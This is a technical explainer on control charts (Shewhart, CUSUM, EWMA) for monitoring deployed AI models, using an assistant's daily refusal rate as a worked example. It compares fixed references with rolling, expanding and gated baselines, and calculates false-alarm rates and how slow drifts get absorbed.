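# Fixed reference limits and adaptive baselines in monitoring deployed models

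## What is a reference, and what does a control chart do with it?

A control chart plots one measurement over time, with limits that show how far the measurement varies when nothing unusual is happening. Factories have used such charts for about a century to decide when a machine needs attention. People who run deployed AI models now use them too. They measure some aspect of a model's behaviour at intervals, compare it with a record of normal behaviour, and investigate when the two differ by more than chance would explain. That record, called the *reference* or baseline, is a set of earlier data or estimates made from them, usually a mean and a standard deviation. Whoever runs the monitor must decide whether to keep the reference fixed, in which case it can go out of date, or update it with incoming data, in which case it can come to treat a fault as normal.

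### Why a monitor needs a reference

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how the provider of a hosted language model can change the model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the interface. A team that builds a product on the model may then see lower accuracy, more refusals of requests that the model used to accept, or output that other programs can no longer read. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a case from 2023, when developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface reported changes in its coding style and handling of instructions. OpenAI had announced no update, and no monitoring alert fired. Requests still return answers after this kind of change, so a team cannot detect it by counting failed requests and has to know what the answers looked like before.

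A control chart plots one number per day, or per whatever interval the team picks. The refusal rate is easy to compute. Computing the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, requires a set of questions with known answers. If there is no answer key, a second model (a "judge") can grade each answer, and the team can plot the mean grade. A change in the judge will then also move the chart.

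Rates and means can hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, therefore uses the share of requests whose outcome differs between two consecutive versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives to request $x$, such as an answer, an abstention or a referral to a human. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, an updated model refuses 20 that it used to answer and answers 20 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate doesn't change, but $D$ is 4%. $D$ still does not measure changes in the content of answers, and a high value can reflect an improvement.

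Measuring the distance between whole sets of responses catches more changes than tracking a refusal rate. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) repeatedly put the same queries to a group of AI agents, turn the responses into numerical vectors, and compute the distances between vectors from different times. They then compress these distances into one number per time point and chart that number. An alarm on this number is harder to interpret than one on a refusal rate, because an engineer usually can't tell from it where to look.

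### An assistant with 1,000 prompts

Take an assistant that answers the same 1,000 prompts every day and normally refuses 5% of them. Because the prompts are an *anchor set*, a fixed collection that the team scores again at intervals, a change in the refusal rate cannot come from users asking different things. If each prompt has a 5% chance of a refusal, independently of the others, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

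$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or 0.69 percentage points. This standard deviation of the plotted quantity, with the process behaving normally, is what "sigma" means below.

In real prompt sets, the model refuses some prompts nearly every time and never refuses others, so the daily refusal count varies less than the formula implies. A fault that affects many prompts at once makes the count vary more. A team with a few weeks of data can check the formula by computing the spread of the daily refusal rates directly.

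*PRISM* (2026), a tool for testing companies' chat assistants, runs on a similar schedule. It runs the full test suite against the deployed assistant once a day and treats any test that used to pass and now fails as drift, which triggers an automatic repair. But a model that samples its words at random can fail a borderline test one day and pass it the next by chance, and this rule would count the failure as drift. Control limits allow for such chance variation.

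### Phase I and Phase II

Statisticians divide control charting into two stages. In Phase I, the team collects data from a period it believes was stable, investigates unusual points, removes those it can trace to a specific fault, and estimates the reference mean $\mu_0$ and sigma from the rest. In Phase II, it compares each new point with these estimates. A process is *in control* while it behaves as the reference describes and *out of control* otherwise.

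Phase I takes judgement because some points fall outside the limits by chance. With the usual limits, a stable process has a 12.6% chance of producing at least one such point in 50, as Bourazas (2026) calculates in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course. A team that deletes every such point sets limits that are too narrow. For medical AI, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) takes the reference values from the period before deployment, which is convenient but works only if conditions before the launch resemble those after it.

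A process can be in control and still perform badly, because control limits come from data on how the process behaves, while a customer or regulator decides what is acceptable. An assistant that consistently refuses 5% of reasonable requests may be in control even if the customer finds that rate unacceptable.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) note in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that most of the literature deals with Phases I and II. They add a Phase III, in which the team checks at regular intervals whether the Phase I estimates still fit and re-estimates them if they do not. They do not specify how long the intervals should be and ask for research on this.

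### Three charts

Walter Shewhart published the first control charts in 1926. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954, and S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959, under the name "geometric moving average". In their standard form, all three use a reference supplied in advance. D. M. Hawkins in 1987 and C. P. Quesenberry in 1991 proposed *self-starting* charts, which estimate the reference during monitoring and so need no separate Phase I.

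A **Shewhart chart** compares each new point $x_t$ with the reference on its own. It raises an alarm when the point falls outside

$$\mu_0 \pm 3\sigma.$$

The assistant's limits are 5% ± 2.07 percentage points, or about 2.9% and 7.1%. A day with 71 or more refusals exceeds the upper limit and raises an alarm. The chart works best for detecting large, sudden changes and single extreme values. It doesn't use earlier points, so ten days in a row at 6.5% raise no alarm.

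A **CUSUM chart** adds up the evidence. Write $y_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma$ for the deviation in units of sigma. Two running sums, one for each direction, start at zero:

$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - y_t - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls both sums back towards zero while the process is in control, and the maximum stops them from going negative, so a long run of good readings cannot offset a later fault. The best $k$ is half the shift the team most wants to catch. A common choice is $k = 0.5$, which targets a shift of one sigma.

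If the assistant's refusal rate rises by one sigma, to 5.69%, and stays there, each day adds 0.5 to the upper sum on average. With $h = 4.77$, the sum passes the limit after about ten days, even if no single day looks unusual. For the size of shift it targets, a CUSUM has an average delay at least as short as that of any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. Bourazas credits this result to a 1986 proof by G. V. Moustakides. The result applies only to that size of shift. A Shewhart limit is a CUSUM with $k = 3$ and $h = 0$, so it is the best chart for a jump of six sigma.

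An **EWMA chart** plots a weighted average of all points so far:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}, \qquad z_0 = \mu_0$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The newest point has weight $\lambda$, the one before it $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on down. Averaging makes the plotted line smoother than the raw data, so the limits can sit closer to the reference mean:

$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

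The term in square brackets soon approaches 1. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2.703$. With these settings, the assistant's limits settle at about 4.6% and 5.4%. At $\lambda = 1$, the average contains only the newest point and the chart is a Shewhart chart again.

The charts give different results on a data set in Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The data set has 16 values, with a reference mean of 0 and a sigma of 1. The largest value is 2.6, so a Shewhart chart with limits at ±3 never raises an alarm. The last four values are 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0, all above the mean. At the sixteenth value, a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ reaches 5.1, above its limit of 5, and an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.25$ reaches 1.17, above its limit of 1.13.

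CUSUM and EWMA charts detect small, lasting shifts about equally well. The EWMA is easier to explain, but the CUSUM has a stronger theoretical basis. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run one of them alongside a Shewhart chart to detect sudden jumps.

### How often a chart raises an alarm

The usual measure of a control chart's performance is its *average run length* (ARL), the mean number of points until an alarm. The ARL should be long while the process is in control, because any alarm then is false, and short once the process is out of control.

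For a Shewhart chart the calculation is brief. If the plotted values follow a normal distribution, a point from an in-control process lies more than three sigma above the mean with probability 0.00135, and more than three sigma below it with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm at each point is therefore $\alpha = 0.0027$. If the points are independent, the ARL satisfies

$$\text{ARL} = 1 + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ARL}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ARL} = \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{0.0027} \approx 370.$$

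The first equation holds because the chart always uses one point and, with probability $1-\alpha$, then returns to its starting state. With one point a day, the chart gives about one false alarm a year. A team that watches 50 independent metrics this way gets about one a week.

Run lengths vary widely around their mean. Half of all in-control charts raise their first false alarm within 257 points, and a few go more than 1,000 points without one.

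We can calculate the delay in detecting a real change the same way. When the mean moves up by one sigma, the upper limit is only two sigma away, so the chance of an alarm at each point rises to about 0.023 and the ARL falls to 44. Siegmund's approximation for CUSUM run lengths, which Bourazas reproduces, gives the comparison below for a two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4.77$. The rates in brackets are calculated with sigma fixed at 0.69 points.

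| Lasting shift in the mean | ARL, Shewhart chart | ARL, CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% refusals) | 370 | 370 |
| Half a sigma (5.34%) | 155 | 35 |
| One sigma (5.69%) | 44 | 10 |

For a jump of three sigma the Shewhart chart needs two points on average, and the CUSUM has no advantage left.

These figures depend on assumptions, some of which often fail in practice. Three sigma is a convention. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls the accepted risk "purely arbitrary" and leaves it to management. The normal distribution fits the assistant's refusal counts fairly well, because 50 expected refusals a day is a large enough number, but it fits rare events badly. If a serious failure occurs 0.8 times per sample on average, the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009 by NIST's calculation, or about one false alarm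 every 110 samples.

Dependence between successive points does more damage. Bourazas shows that the in-control ARL of a one-sided CUSUM drops from a nominal 200 to 38 when each point carries over half of the previous point's deviation. The calculation also assumes that $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ are known. Estimating them from a short Phase I introduces error that shifts each chart's false-alarm rate.

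An ARL suits a process that runs indefinitely. Conversations end, so *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) bases its limits on the share of stable dialogues with a false alarm. It runs CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on the quality of a language model's turns in a dialogue, and picks for each detector the most sensitive threshold that keeps this share at or below a chosen level. The stable dialogues serve as the reference, and the calibration uses no data with a real change.

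### Four ways to treat the reference

So far, $\mu_0$ has been fixed. We now use $\hat\mu_t$ for the reference mean at time $t$. Four policies for computing $\hat\mu_t$ differ in which earlier points they include.

A **fixed reference** uses the $m$ points of Phase I and nothing else:

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i \quad \text{for every } t > m$$

The team may still replace it on purpose, on a recorded date, with another fixed reference. That is a *reset*.

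A **rolling baseline** uses the most recent $w$ points:

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w}^{t-1} x_i, \qquad \hat\mu_{t+1} = \hat\mu_t + \frac{x_t - x_{t-w}}{w}$$

Each new point pushes the oldest one out. Helm and colleagues call this adaptive control and set it against fixed control.

An **expanding baseline** keeps everything since the start:

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_i, \qquad \hat\mu_{t+1} = \hat\mu_t + \frac{x_t - \hat\mu_t}{t}$$

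In practice, users leave out points that raised an alarm and reduce the count in the formula to match. Each new point has less weight as time passes. On day 400 its weight is 1/400, whereas in a 30-day rolling baseline it is always 1/30. Self-starting charts work this way, and Quesenberry's version can begin at the third point. It divides the distance between the new point and the running mean by the running standard deviation, then converts the result so that it follows a standard normal distribution even when the estimates come from only a few points. However, changed data that raise no alarm enter the estimates and make the change harder to detect, a weakness Bourazas calls shift absorption.

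**Gated updating** admits a point only after a test suggests that it is in control. If $A_{t-1}$ is the set of points admitted so far,

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{|A_{t-1}|}\sum_{i \in A_{t-1}} x_i, \qquad A_t = \begin{cases} A_{t-1} \cup \{t\} & \text{if the test passes} \\ A_{t-1} & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Statisticians use the term cautious learning for updating a baseline only with new data that pass a test. The test can simply be whether a point falls within the chart's own control limits, the rule that Huberts and colleagues simulate. This is equivalent to using an expanding baseline that leaves out points that triggered an alarm. Stricter tests require more evidence before new data are added.

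Under the three policies that learn, the estimate of sigma also changes with the data. For the assistant this happens automatically, because sigma depends on the refusal rate. If the reference mean rises from 5% to 6%, sigma grows to 0.75 percentage points and the limits move from 2.9% and 7.1% to about 3.7% and 8.3%. A day with 75 refusals would then no longer raise an alarm.

An EWMA chart tests an average of recent data, $z_t$, against a mean $\mu_0$ that stays fixed after Phase I. A chart with an adaptive reference instead tests the newest point against an average of recent data. The two are easy to confuse because both averages can even use the same recursion.

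Suppose, ignoring daily noise, that the assistant's refusal rate jumps from 5% to 6% and stays there. An EWMA with $\lambda = 0.1$ climbs towards 6%, crosses its upper limit of about 5.4% on the sixth day, and stays above it while the rate remains at 6%. If the same average is instead used as the reference for a Shewhart chart, the first day at 6% lies one point above the reference, well inside the limits. After 22 days the gap has shrunk to a tenth of a point, and 6% counts as normal on the chart.

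A gradual rise is harder to detect than a jump. If the assistant's true refusal rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, the expected daily count grows by one refusal every ten days, while sigma is about seven refusals. The rate reaches 6% after 100 days and the original upper limit after about 207.

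## How many false alarms does a fixed reference cause?

A three-sigma chart with a correct reference gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. False alarms are more frequent if the team estimated the reference from too little data, because the limits are then wrong from the first day, or if normal behaviour has moved since the reference was set. Collecting more reference data reduces the estimation error but does not correct an outdated reference.

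### A reference estimated from too little data

Suppose the team running the assistant has 30 days of refusal rates and computes the mean and sigma from them. A typical error in the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18 sigma, and a typical error in sigma is about 13%. Both errors stay in the limits as long as the reference stays fixed.

Let $e$ be the error in the mean, in units of the true sigma, and $r$ the estimated sigma divided by the true one. For a Shewhart chart with normally distributed points,

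$$\text{ARL}(e, r) = \frac{1}{\Phi(-3r-e) + \Phi(-3r+e)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. This is the chart's *conditional ARL*, its mean run length given the reference sample that the team happened to collect. The average over all the samples it might have collected is the *unconditional ARL*.

If the team estimates sigma 10% too low, the limits are at 2.7 true sigma and the ARL is 144. An estimate 10% too high gives an ARL of 1,034. Together, two such charts raise 46% more false alarms than two charts with correct limits, because the narrow chart adds more false alarms than the wide chart prevents. This happens even though their mean ARL is 589, above the target of 370.

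Huberts and colleagues simulated this for charts that plot the mean of five measurements. They built 100,000 charts for each reference size, kept the limits fixed, and set all three types of chart to have an ARL of 370 if the reference were exactly right. The table gives the mean conditional ARL, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Reference samples of five | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
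|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,434 (33 to 1,897) | 205 (5 to 264) | 156 (5 to 235) |
| 200 | 373 (264 to 497) | 257 (106 to 401) | 248 (96 to 396) |
| 2,000 | 371 (335 to 409) | 347 (299 to 389) | 346 (292 to 391) |

With five reference samples, the Shewhart charts have a mean false-alarm rate of 0.0117 per point, over four times the intended 0.0027. A team watching 50 metrics with references this short would get about four false alarms a week instead of one. The mean ARL is less informative. It is almost four times the target, even though a tenth of the charts have an ARL of 33 or less. Some references overestimate sigma so badly that their charts almost never raise an alarm, and these few enormous run lengths outweigh many short ones in the mean.

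The CUSUM and EWMA run lengths in the table are probably too short. Huberts and colleagues also counted false alarms, and found a mean rate of 0.00319, or one in 313 points, for CUSUM charts with 200 reference samples. A mean ARL of 257 is inconsistent with that rate, because the mean ARL cannot be lower than the reciprocal of the mean rate. Based on the counted rates, the worst tenth of these charts have an ARL of 232 or less, rather than 106 or less. This is still a little worse than the Shewhart chart's 264.

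CUSUM and EWMA charts are more sensitive than Shewhart charts to an error in the reference mean, because they are designed to detect small, lasting shifts and a slightly wrong mean has the same effect as one. With the assistant's 30-day reference, an error of 0.18 sigma in the mean alone lowers the Shewhart chart's ARL from 370 to about 320. The same error lowers the CUSUM chart's ARL to about 180, by Siegmund's approximation.

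Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, also found that the Shewhart chart's conditional ARL depends almost entirely on the error in sigma, while an error in the mean also affects the other two charts. They nevertheless conclude that estimation error affects the Shewhart chart most, because its conditional ARLs vary most. With 50 single measurements as the reference and a target ARL of 200, the standard deviation of its conditional ARL was 1,362. Much of that spread comes from very long run lengths, which do not add false alarms. Given the same reference sample, the Shewhart chart nearly always had a longer in-control ARL than the CUSUM, so it is the safer of the two for a team worried about false alarms.

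The recommended amount of reference data has grown steadily. Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), in *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, trace this growth from the textbook rule of 20 to 40 samples of about five measurements. In 1993 Quesenberry recommended 100 samples of five, or 300 single measurements, so that charts would perform correctly on average. Later authors wanted nearly every individual chart to come close to its target, and recommended several thousand measurements for charts that monitor spread. For one such chart, Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne (2015), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, concluded that no realistic amount of reference data is enough. A team that plots one point a day needs ten months to reach 300 points and five and a half years to reach 2,000, by which time it will probably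 have replaced the model. Adding in-control data to the reference as they arrive would also reduce the error, and this is the main statistical argument for updating the reference.

### Widening the limits

If the team cannot collect more data, it can widen the limits to allow for the error. Choosing limits that make the unconditional ARL equal to the target can narrow them instead, as Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*. A few very long run lengths inflate the average, so bringing it down to the target requires narrower limits, which give even more charts short run lengths.

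They instead choose limits that give a high probability, usually 90%, that the conditional ARL is at least the target. For a Shewhart chart of single, normally distributed points, this amounts to finding a *tolerance interval*, a range that with 90% confidence contains at least 99.73% of future in-control values. A standard approximation puts the limits at $\hat\mu \pm L\hat\sigma$, with

$$L \approx 3\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)(1+1/m)}{\chi^2_{0.1,\,m-1}}}.$$

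Here $m$ is the number of reference points, and $\chi^2_{0.1,\,m-1}$ is the 10th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For 250 points, $L$ is 3.19. In *spcadjust*, a paper on their software for these calculations, Gandy and Kvaløy (2017) obtain 3.209 by simulation for the same number of points. They also calculate that keeping the limits at three sigma would guarantee an ARL of only 213 with the same confidence. For the assistant's 30 days, $L$ is 3.69.

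CUSUM charts have no such simple formula, so Gandy and Kvaløy use a *bootstrap*, which imitates the collection of the reference on a computer:

1. Estimate the distribution of in-control data from the real reference.
2. Draw many artificial references of the same size from that estimate.
3. For each artificial reference, calculate the limit that a team would naively choose, and the limit that it would need to reach the target ARL if the estimate from step 1 were the truth.
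4. Raise the real chart's limit by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the artificial cases.

They tested this on one-sided CUSUM charts with 50 reference points and a target ARL of 100. Without the adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than a fifth had an ARL below 50. With it, 90% reached the target.

The software paper has an example with 100 simulated reference points and a target average run length (ARL) of 500. The points came from a distribution with a sigma of 1, but the sigma estimated from them was 0.921. By Siegmund's approximation, the naive limit of 4.1 produces a true ARL of about 225. The bootstrap raises the limit to 5.5 and the ARL to about 790.

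Gandy and Kvaløy report that the wider limits delay detection only slightly, and Faraz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their chart of spread. That is reasonable for a CUSUM tuned to the shift that occurs. In the example with 100 reference points, the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift grows from about eight points to ten. The delay grows much more for a Shewhart chart with a short reference. If the assistant's 30-day estimates are correct, moving the limits from 3 to 3.69 sigma lengthens the delay from 44 days to 280 for a one-sigma shift, and from two days to four for a three-sigma shift. Does and colleagues cite a comparison of charts with limits adjusted in this way, in which the CUSUM was fastest for almost all sizes of shift and the Shewhart chart was competitive only for very large ones.

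The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution. When Gandy and Kvaløy applied limits based on a normal distribution to strongly skewed data, the charts missed the guaranteed level. Drawing the artificial references directly from the real data worked better, especially with 500 points. They advise against this method for Shewhart charts with small references, because those charts depend on extreme values that a small sample rarely contains.

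A team that charts refusal counts may need to adjust its limits less. In *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths*, Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga found that for np charts, which track counts, adjusting the limits is not always necessary. One likely reason is that a simple count has only one unknown, the refusal rate, which also determines sigma. If the daily counts vary more than the formula predicts, the team loses this advantage because it has to estimate sigma separately.

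### Should a team care about its own chart or the average chart?

Statisticians disagree about which ARL a designer should control. Does and colleagues favour the conditional ARL because a team has only one reference sample, and a good average across other teams doesn't help if its own chart raises an alarm every month. Gandy and Kvaløy add that users commonly keep the same estimates after an alarm and may run several charts on them, so one unlucky sample causes repeated problems.

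In 2015 Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer applied the conditional view to self-starting charts. They found that in-control ARLs still differed considerably between users, depending on the first few warm-up points, though surprisingly little compared with charts that use an ordinary Phase I.

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, replied that the conditional ARL is irrelevant to these charts. A self-starting CUSUM requires new warm-up data after every alarm, so each warm-up sample produces only one run length. Over many restarts, the user's average run length approaches the unconditional ARL, which equals the target exactly if the data are normal. The conditional ARL describes a user who reuses the same warm-up data after each alarm, which breaks the chart's rules.

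They compare this with a two-sample t-test, whose 5% error rate holds over repetitions in which both samples are drawn anew. If one sample's mean stayed fixed at its observed value, the error rate would be different, but nobody considers that a defect of the test.

The reply is convincing for the charts it defends, but it hardly helps a team that freezes its reference, investigates a false alarm, finds nothing and carries on with the same limits. The conditional ARL describes exactly that team's situation. Even with a self-starting chart, where the chance of an early false alarm is correct before the team collects the warm-up data, a team that plots one point a day and gets a false alarm once a year would wait decades for its luck to average out.

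### When normal behaviour has moved

Now suppose the reference was exactly right, and then the provider updates the model. The assistant starts refusing a few more prompts, and the team looks at them and decides that the refusals are justified. If the rate has risen by $\delta$ sigma, the Shewhart chart's ARL becomes

$$\text{ARL}(\delta) = \frac{1}{\Phi(\delta-3) + \Phi(-\delta-3)}.$$

A harmless shift of one sigma causes a false alarm after 44 points on average, the same delay as for a harmful shift of that size, because the chart does not measure whether a change matters. For a shift of two sigma, the average delay is 6.3 points.

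A fixed reference also keeps causing alarms after the team has understood the change. The table shows the expected number of alarms in a year of daily points if the team restarts the CUSUM from zero after each one.

| Harmless lasting shift | Shewhart alarms a year | CUSUM alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% refusals) | 1 | 1 |
| Half a sigma (5.34%) | 2 | 10 |
| One sigma (5.69%) | 8 | 37 |
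| Two sigma (6.38%) | 58 | 95 |

The CUSUM's sensitivity to small shifts is a great advantage when a shift is a fault, but here it causes more than four times as many alarms for a change of 0.69 percentage points.

Testing more prompts each day makes this worse. With 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000, sigma falls to 0.22 percentage points, so the same harmless change of 0.69 points becomes a 3.2-sigma shift, and the Shewhart chart raises an alarm on more than half of all days. Larger samples make the reference more precise, but they also make the chart react to changes too small to matter.

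### Slow swings and weekly cycles

Normal behaviour can also move back and forth without settling at a new level. If high days tend to follow high days, the points are *autocorrelated*. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, name frequent sampling as one cause, so a team that switches from daily to hourly points can expect more autocorrelation.

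Autocorrelation makes a CUSUM raise false alarms because the chart adds up runs of high points that arise by chance. On a Shewhart chart, the number of false alarms depends largely on how the team estimates sigma. A common method for single measurements uses the average absolute difference between successive points. Autocorrelated points lie close to their neighbours, so this method underestimates the overall spread. If each point carries over half of the previous point's deviation, the estimate is only 71% of the true sigma. Limits meant to be at three sigma are then at 2.1 sigma, and one normal point in 29 falls outside them. Computing the standard deviation of the whole reference avoids most of this error if the reference is long enough to include several slow swings.

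Weekly cycles affect charts of live traffic because different people may use the assistant at weekends. Suppose the assistant's weekend refusal rate is normally two sigma higher than its weekday rate, and the team built the reference from weekdays alone. The Shewhart chart will then raise about 17 false alarms a year, nearly all at weekends.

Including weekends in the reference removes most of these alarms but hides faults, because the difference between weekdays and weekends then counts as ordinary variation and widens the limits. The weekday refusal rate would have to rise by 4.6 sigma to reach the upper limit. The team can keep separate references for weekdays and weekends, although each then has fewer points. It can also predict each day's rate with a regression model and chart the difference between actual and predicted rates. The model's coefficients contain estimation error too, and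 Gandy and Kvaløy extend their bootstrap to cover it.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

Does and colleagues warn that false alarms waste time and that too many can lead people to ignore a chart. This is plausible, but they present no data on it. Research on what people do after an alarm is scarce across manufacturing. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) found that most of the work they examined relies on statistical models and that few studies had followed real decisions forward in time to see whether a statistical signal led to the right action.

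People might stop responding to alarms if most of them are false. Suppose the assistant develops two real faults a year and the chart catches both. With a correct reference, two of the year's three alarms are real. After a harmless shift of two sigma, only two of the year's 60 alarms are real, so an engineer who dismisses every alarm will be right about 97% of the time.

Acting on a false alarm can also do direct harm. Does and colleagues list increased variability among the harms of false alarms, because an operator who adjusts a stable process in response to chance variation makes it less stable. PRISM's automatic repairs carry this risk too, since a chance failure can lead to changes in an assistant that was working properly.

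## Why can a learning baseline miss a slow drift?

A rolling or expanding baseline avoids the repeated alarms that follow a harmless shift, because new data move its mean towards the new level. Data from a fault move the mean in the same way, so the baseline can adapt to the fault before the chart raises an alarm. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the fault grows and how quickly new data enter the baseline. We can work this out with simple algebra for a sudden lasting shift and for a steady drift.

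### A sudden shift under a rolling baseline

Suppose the mean rises by $\delta$ sigma and stays there. When the first changed point arrives, a rolling baseline of $w$ points still contains only old data, so the expected gap between the new point and the baseline mean is the full $\delta$. Once the baseline contains $j$ changed points, the gap is

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{j}{w}\right),$$

and at $j = w$ it is zero. Helm and colleagues prove the corresponding lemma about alarms: after a lasting shift in the mean, the chance of an alarm can exceed the false-alarm rate only during the first $w$ points.

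A Shewhart chart with a rolling baseline tests the ratio $(x_t - \hat\mu_t)/\hat\sigma_t$. Once $w$ points have passed since an upward shift, $x_t$ and every point in the baseline are higher by the same amount. That amount cancels in the numerator, and it doesn't affect $\hat\sigma_t$, because adding a constant to a set of numbers leaves their spread unchanged. From then on, the chart raises exactly the alarms it would have raised without the shift.

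Helm and colleagues state the lemma for independent data, but the cancellation also works for autocorrelated data. They warn that the alarm rate may settle at a different level if the variance changes along with the mean. Widening the distribution without changing its shape doesn't have this effect, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. A change in shape, such as more frequent extreme values, can alter the alarm rate permanently.

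The table shows the chance that a three-sigma Shewhart chart raises at least one alarm in the 30 days after a shift. It assumes that sigma is known and ignores chance errors in the reference mean.

| Lasting shift | 30-day rolling baseline | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% refusals) | 8% | 8% |
| One sigma (5.69%) | 23% | 50% |
| Two sigma (6.38%) | 75% | 99% |
| Three sigma (7.07%) | 99% | nearly 100% |

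For a one-sigma shift, the chart with the fixed reference has a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm on each later day, so it will almost certainly raise one within a few months. The rolling chart is back at its false-alarm rate. If the rolling chart raises an alarm in the third month, an engineer who compares that day with the previous 30 will find nothing wrong.

The rolling chart does worse than this if it also re-estimates sigma from the window, because a mix of old and new data is more spread out than either alone. Five days after a three-sigma shift, the gap to a 30-day baseline is still 2.5 sigma, but the estimated sigma is about 1.5 times the true one, so the chart shows a gap of only 1.7 estimated sigma. Helm and colleagues treat the estimated sigma as roughly constant while the window fills, which is reasonable for small shifts but too optimistic for large ones.

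The false-alarm rate the chart returns to also depends on the window length. For normally distributed data, Helm and colleagues derive it from Student's $t$ distribution. With three-sigma limits, the rate is about 0.0062 for a window of 30 points, or one alarm in 160 points, and 0.0031 for a window of 200. A short window therefore produces more false alarms, as well as leaving less time to detect a real change.

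A CUSUM on the rolling gap recovers part of the loss. Until the gap shrinks below the allowance $k$, its upper sum grows on average by a total of about

$$\frac{w(\delta-k)^2}{2\delta},$$

after which the sum falls back towards zero. For a one-sigma shift with $k = 0.5$ and a 30-day window, the sum climbs to about 3.75, short of the limit of 4.77, so an alarm requires some help from chance. The window needs about 38 points for the average path to reach the limit.

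### A sudden shift under an expanding baseline

An expanding baseline never discards its old data, so it absorbs a shift more slowly. If it contains $n$ stable points and then $j$ changed ones, the gap is

$$\delta\,\frac{n}{n+j}.$$

The gap halves once there are as many changed points as stable ones. This takes 30 days if the baseline holds 30 stable days, and a year if it holds a year. A fault that begins soon after a monitor launches is therefore the hardest to catch. Bourazas makes the same point about self-starting charts, which use an expanding baseline, and advises acting quickly on the first signal because a later one may be weaker or never come.

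His lecture course has a simulated example with 10 points from a stable process, followed by 20 whose mean is one sigma higher. A self-starting CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 4.5$ does detect this shift.

The formula for the gap shows why a learning baseline can miss a slow drift, and why the result depends on the settings. If we add up the expected gaps, subtracting $k$ each time, the sum reaches about 4.7 after ten changed points, peaks near 6.7 after 30 and is back at zero after about 95. A conventional CUSUM that uses the true mean reaches 4.5 after six points and keeps rising while the fault lasts.

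With the more common $k = 0.5$, the self-starting sum peaks at about 2.2, less than half the usual limit of 4.77. The average path would reach that limit only with roughly 24 stable points before the shift, instead of ten. These figures slightly overstate the self-starting chart's performance because they don't include the growth in its estimate of sigma as data from after the shift enter.

Bourazas recommends Bayesian versions of these charts, in which the team states in advance what it believes about the mean. In his example with normal data and a known sigma, a prior with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ has the same weight as $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ stable points. A prior standard deviation of 0.18 sigma therefore counts as about 30 extra points. Together with ten real points, it behaves like about 40, so the gap takes about 40 changed points to halve, up from ten. The prior works as a partly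 fixed reference, so if it is wrong, the chart will have some of the false alarms that a wrong fixed reference causes.

### A steady drift

Suppose the mean rises by $b$ at every point, starting at $t = 1$, so it is $\mu_0 + bt$ at time $t$. Ignoring noise, we compare each new point with the three kinds of reference.

A fixed reference stays at $\mu_0$, so the gap is $bt$ and grows without limit.

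A rolling baseline averages the points from $t-w$ to $t-1$. These are on average $(w+1)/2$ steps old, so once the whole window lies within the drift the gap is

$$bt - \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} b(t-i) = \frac{b(w+1)}{2}.$$

This doesn't depend on $t$. The mean can move any distance from its starting value, and the gap stays the same.

An expanding baseline that began with $n$ stable points has the gap

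$$bt\;\frac{2n+t-1}{2(n+t-1)}.$$

Early in the drift, this gap is close to $bt$, and in the long run it approaches half of $bt$. The expanding baseline therefore absorbs at most about half of the total drift, and if sigma is known, the gap still grows until it crosses any limit.

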